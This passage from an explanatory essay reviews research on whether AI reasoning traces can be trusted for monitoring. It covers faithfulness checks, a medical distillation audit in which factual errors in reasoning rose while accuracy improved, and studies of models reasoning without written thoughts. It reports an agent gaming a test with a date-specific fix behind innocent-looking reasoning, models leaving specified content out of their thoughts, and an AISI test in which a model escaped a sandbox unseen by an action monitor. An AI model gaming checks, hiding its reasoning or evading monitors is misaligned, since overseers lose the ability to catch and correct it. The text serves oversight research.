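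Readers can still check the agent's actions. But *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem. In the leap-day case, the edit is also a clue, because a genuine fix would not refer to one specific year.

Ye and colleagues' main method suggests a way to automate such a check. They hold that a faithful reason should also work on similar problems. They turn a model's written reasoning into a program, run it on the numbers from similar problems, and keep the reasoning only if the program usually gets the right answers. In the leap-day case, a developer could run the repaired function on 29 February 2032. It would probably fail, because the function has a special case only for 2028.

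With Llama-3-8B, selecting for correct answers kept 86% of the mathematics examples, while this stricter check kept 52%. Putting the surviving examples in the model's prompt hardly changed its score on GSM8K (82.1% against 81.9%) but raised its score on questions about dates from 53.6% to 62.8%. The check identifies reasons that work, but the model may not have used those reasons.

It also helps to judge the action separately from its explanation. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, gave a model some evidence, a proposed answer and a written rationale, and asked whether the answer was supported. They then changed only the rationale. When they told the model to check the rationale, inserting a false name or a conflicting conclusion changed the model's verdict in 34% to 55% of cases. Harmless rewording changed it in at most 4%.

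On one set of questions, Zhang and Wu asked the model for separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale. With false names inserted, it still judged 90% of the answers supported, but only 12% of the rationales faithful. Separate verdicts kept a bad explanation from lowering the model's judgment of a good answer. A monitor needs protection against the reverse, a good explanation for a bad action, which the experiment doesn't test directly. Asking the monitor for a verdict on the action before showing it the thought would be an easy precaution.

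### Better medical answers with worse reasons

A student's thoughts can also be false in ways that its answers don't reveal. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, a May 2026 audit of medical reasoning, trained Qwen3-8B on 20,356 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions styled after US medical licensing exams. The teacher wrote most of the traces without seeing the answer. For 870 of them (4.3%), on questions the teacher couldn't get right often enough, the researchers showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that.

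| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in one attempt | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Correct answer by majority vote of 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |

A judge model counted the errors, so the exact rates are uncertain. Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and they also found that the error rate rose after training, by about 13 percentage points. The teacher's steps had an error rate of 17.3% by the judge model's count, so the student wasn't simply copying mistakes.

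In one example, the student chose the right option both before and after training. Before training, it correctly explained why another option was wrong, but afterwards it confused an impaired ability to dilute with an impaired ability to concentrate. It had apparently learned to write like the teacher without acquiring all of the teacher's knowledge. An agent's click, like a choice among a few options, does little to constrain the explanation that comes with it, so the same thing could happen with agents.

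Keeping only the correct answers wouldn't remove the problem. On questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Cautious wording didn't reveal the change either, because the student expressed caution about as often as before while making many more errors. Within a piece of reasoning, though, caution did help locate errors. Steps with words such as "may" were about 24 points more likely to contain one, both before and after training.

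The reasoning written with the answer in view seems to have contributed disproportionately to the rise in errors. When the researchers trained another student without those 870 pieces, the average rise on 500 questions was 11.8 points instead of 16.0, so 4.3% of the data accounted for about a quarter of the rise. But these pieces came from the questions that the teacher found hardest, and training on hard questions may encourage a student to make claims beyond its knowledge whether or not the teacher saw the answer. Other factors also matter, because a student trained on a weaker teacher's reasoning had more answer-conditioned data (11.0%) but a smaller rise in errors.

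The researchers also used an early-answer test to check whether the student was choosing an answer first and then justifying it. After each step of the student's reasoning, they added the words "The answer is (" and measured the probability of each option. They compared these probabilities with the student's eventual answer, right or wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of its eventual answer before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
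| Average step at which it settled on that answer | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Lowest probability of that answer during the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.49 |

The student became less committed to an answer at the start and wavered more along the way. If training had taught it to justify an answer it had already picked, these numbers should have moved the other way. The researchers conclude that the reasoning isn't merely such a justification.

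That conclusion holds only for the simplest version of the hypothesis. Even after training, the student gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.64 before writing anything, and on average it settled within the first two of about seven steps, so much of the text came after the answer was largely fixed. The audit also can't show what happens when all the reasoning is answer-conditioned. Lee and colleagues trained their students only on such reasoning, and those students did learn to state answers early.

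### Monitoring research and other causes of uninformative thoughts

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other reasons that monitoring researchers expect thoughts to become less informative: pressure from monitors during training, graders that accidentally see a model's thoughts, reasoning that happens without written text, and the use of the same model to write both the thoughts and the graded output. The paper adds badly specified rewards, but it doesn't list training on another model's reconstructed thoughts.

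OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) comes closer. It studies two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and changing what its thoughts contain when asked (controllability). It finds that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written thoughts, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability.

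"Model-generated data" could include reconstructed thoughts, but the study's summary doesn't mention them specifically. Training on reconstructed thoughts also wouldn't necessarily increase controllability, because the student learns a particular way of writing, not how to change its writing on request. Controllability seems more likely to increase if the training data pairs instructions about how to reason with thoughts that follow them.

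Controllability is an imperfect guide. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, but the November study found that such training can raise it. The effect may depend on the kind of training. *The First Few Tokens Matter* finds that the relationship between controllability and success at monitoring depends on the test and the kind of control researchers use.

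A student that can choose its action without writing anything needs its written thought less, and can more easily learn to use it to explain the action. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models get better at reasoning without written thoughts as their pretraining improves. Future students may therefore depend less on their thoughts, whoever wrote the thoughts they trained on.

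AISI's tests of recent models support this. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese technology news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

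These are pre-release tests of models that developers have trained in many ways. They can show that thoughts are becoming less reliable, but not whether reconstructed thoughts contributed. To find out, researchers would have to vary only the thoughts in the training data.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions and recommends looking for the earliest one that fails. This is a useful way to think about the leap-day edit, where the thought contains no sign of the cheating. Even a monitor that is excellent at reading thoughts could miss it, so the monitor would have to rely on the action.

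AISI also measured how well a monitor catches agents when it sees only their actions. It told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which the model, a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Watching actions still works in some cases, but it is becoming a weaker substitute for reading thoughts that disclose what the agent is doing.
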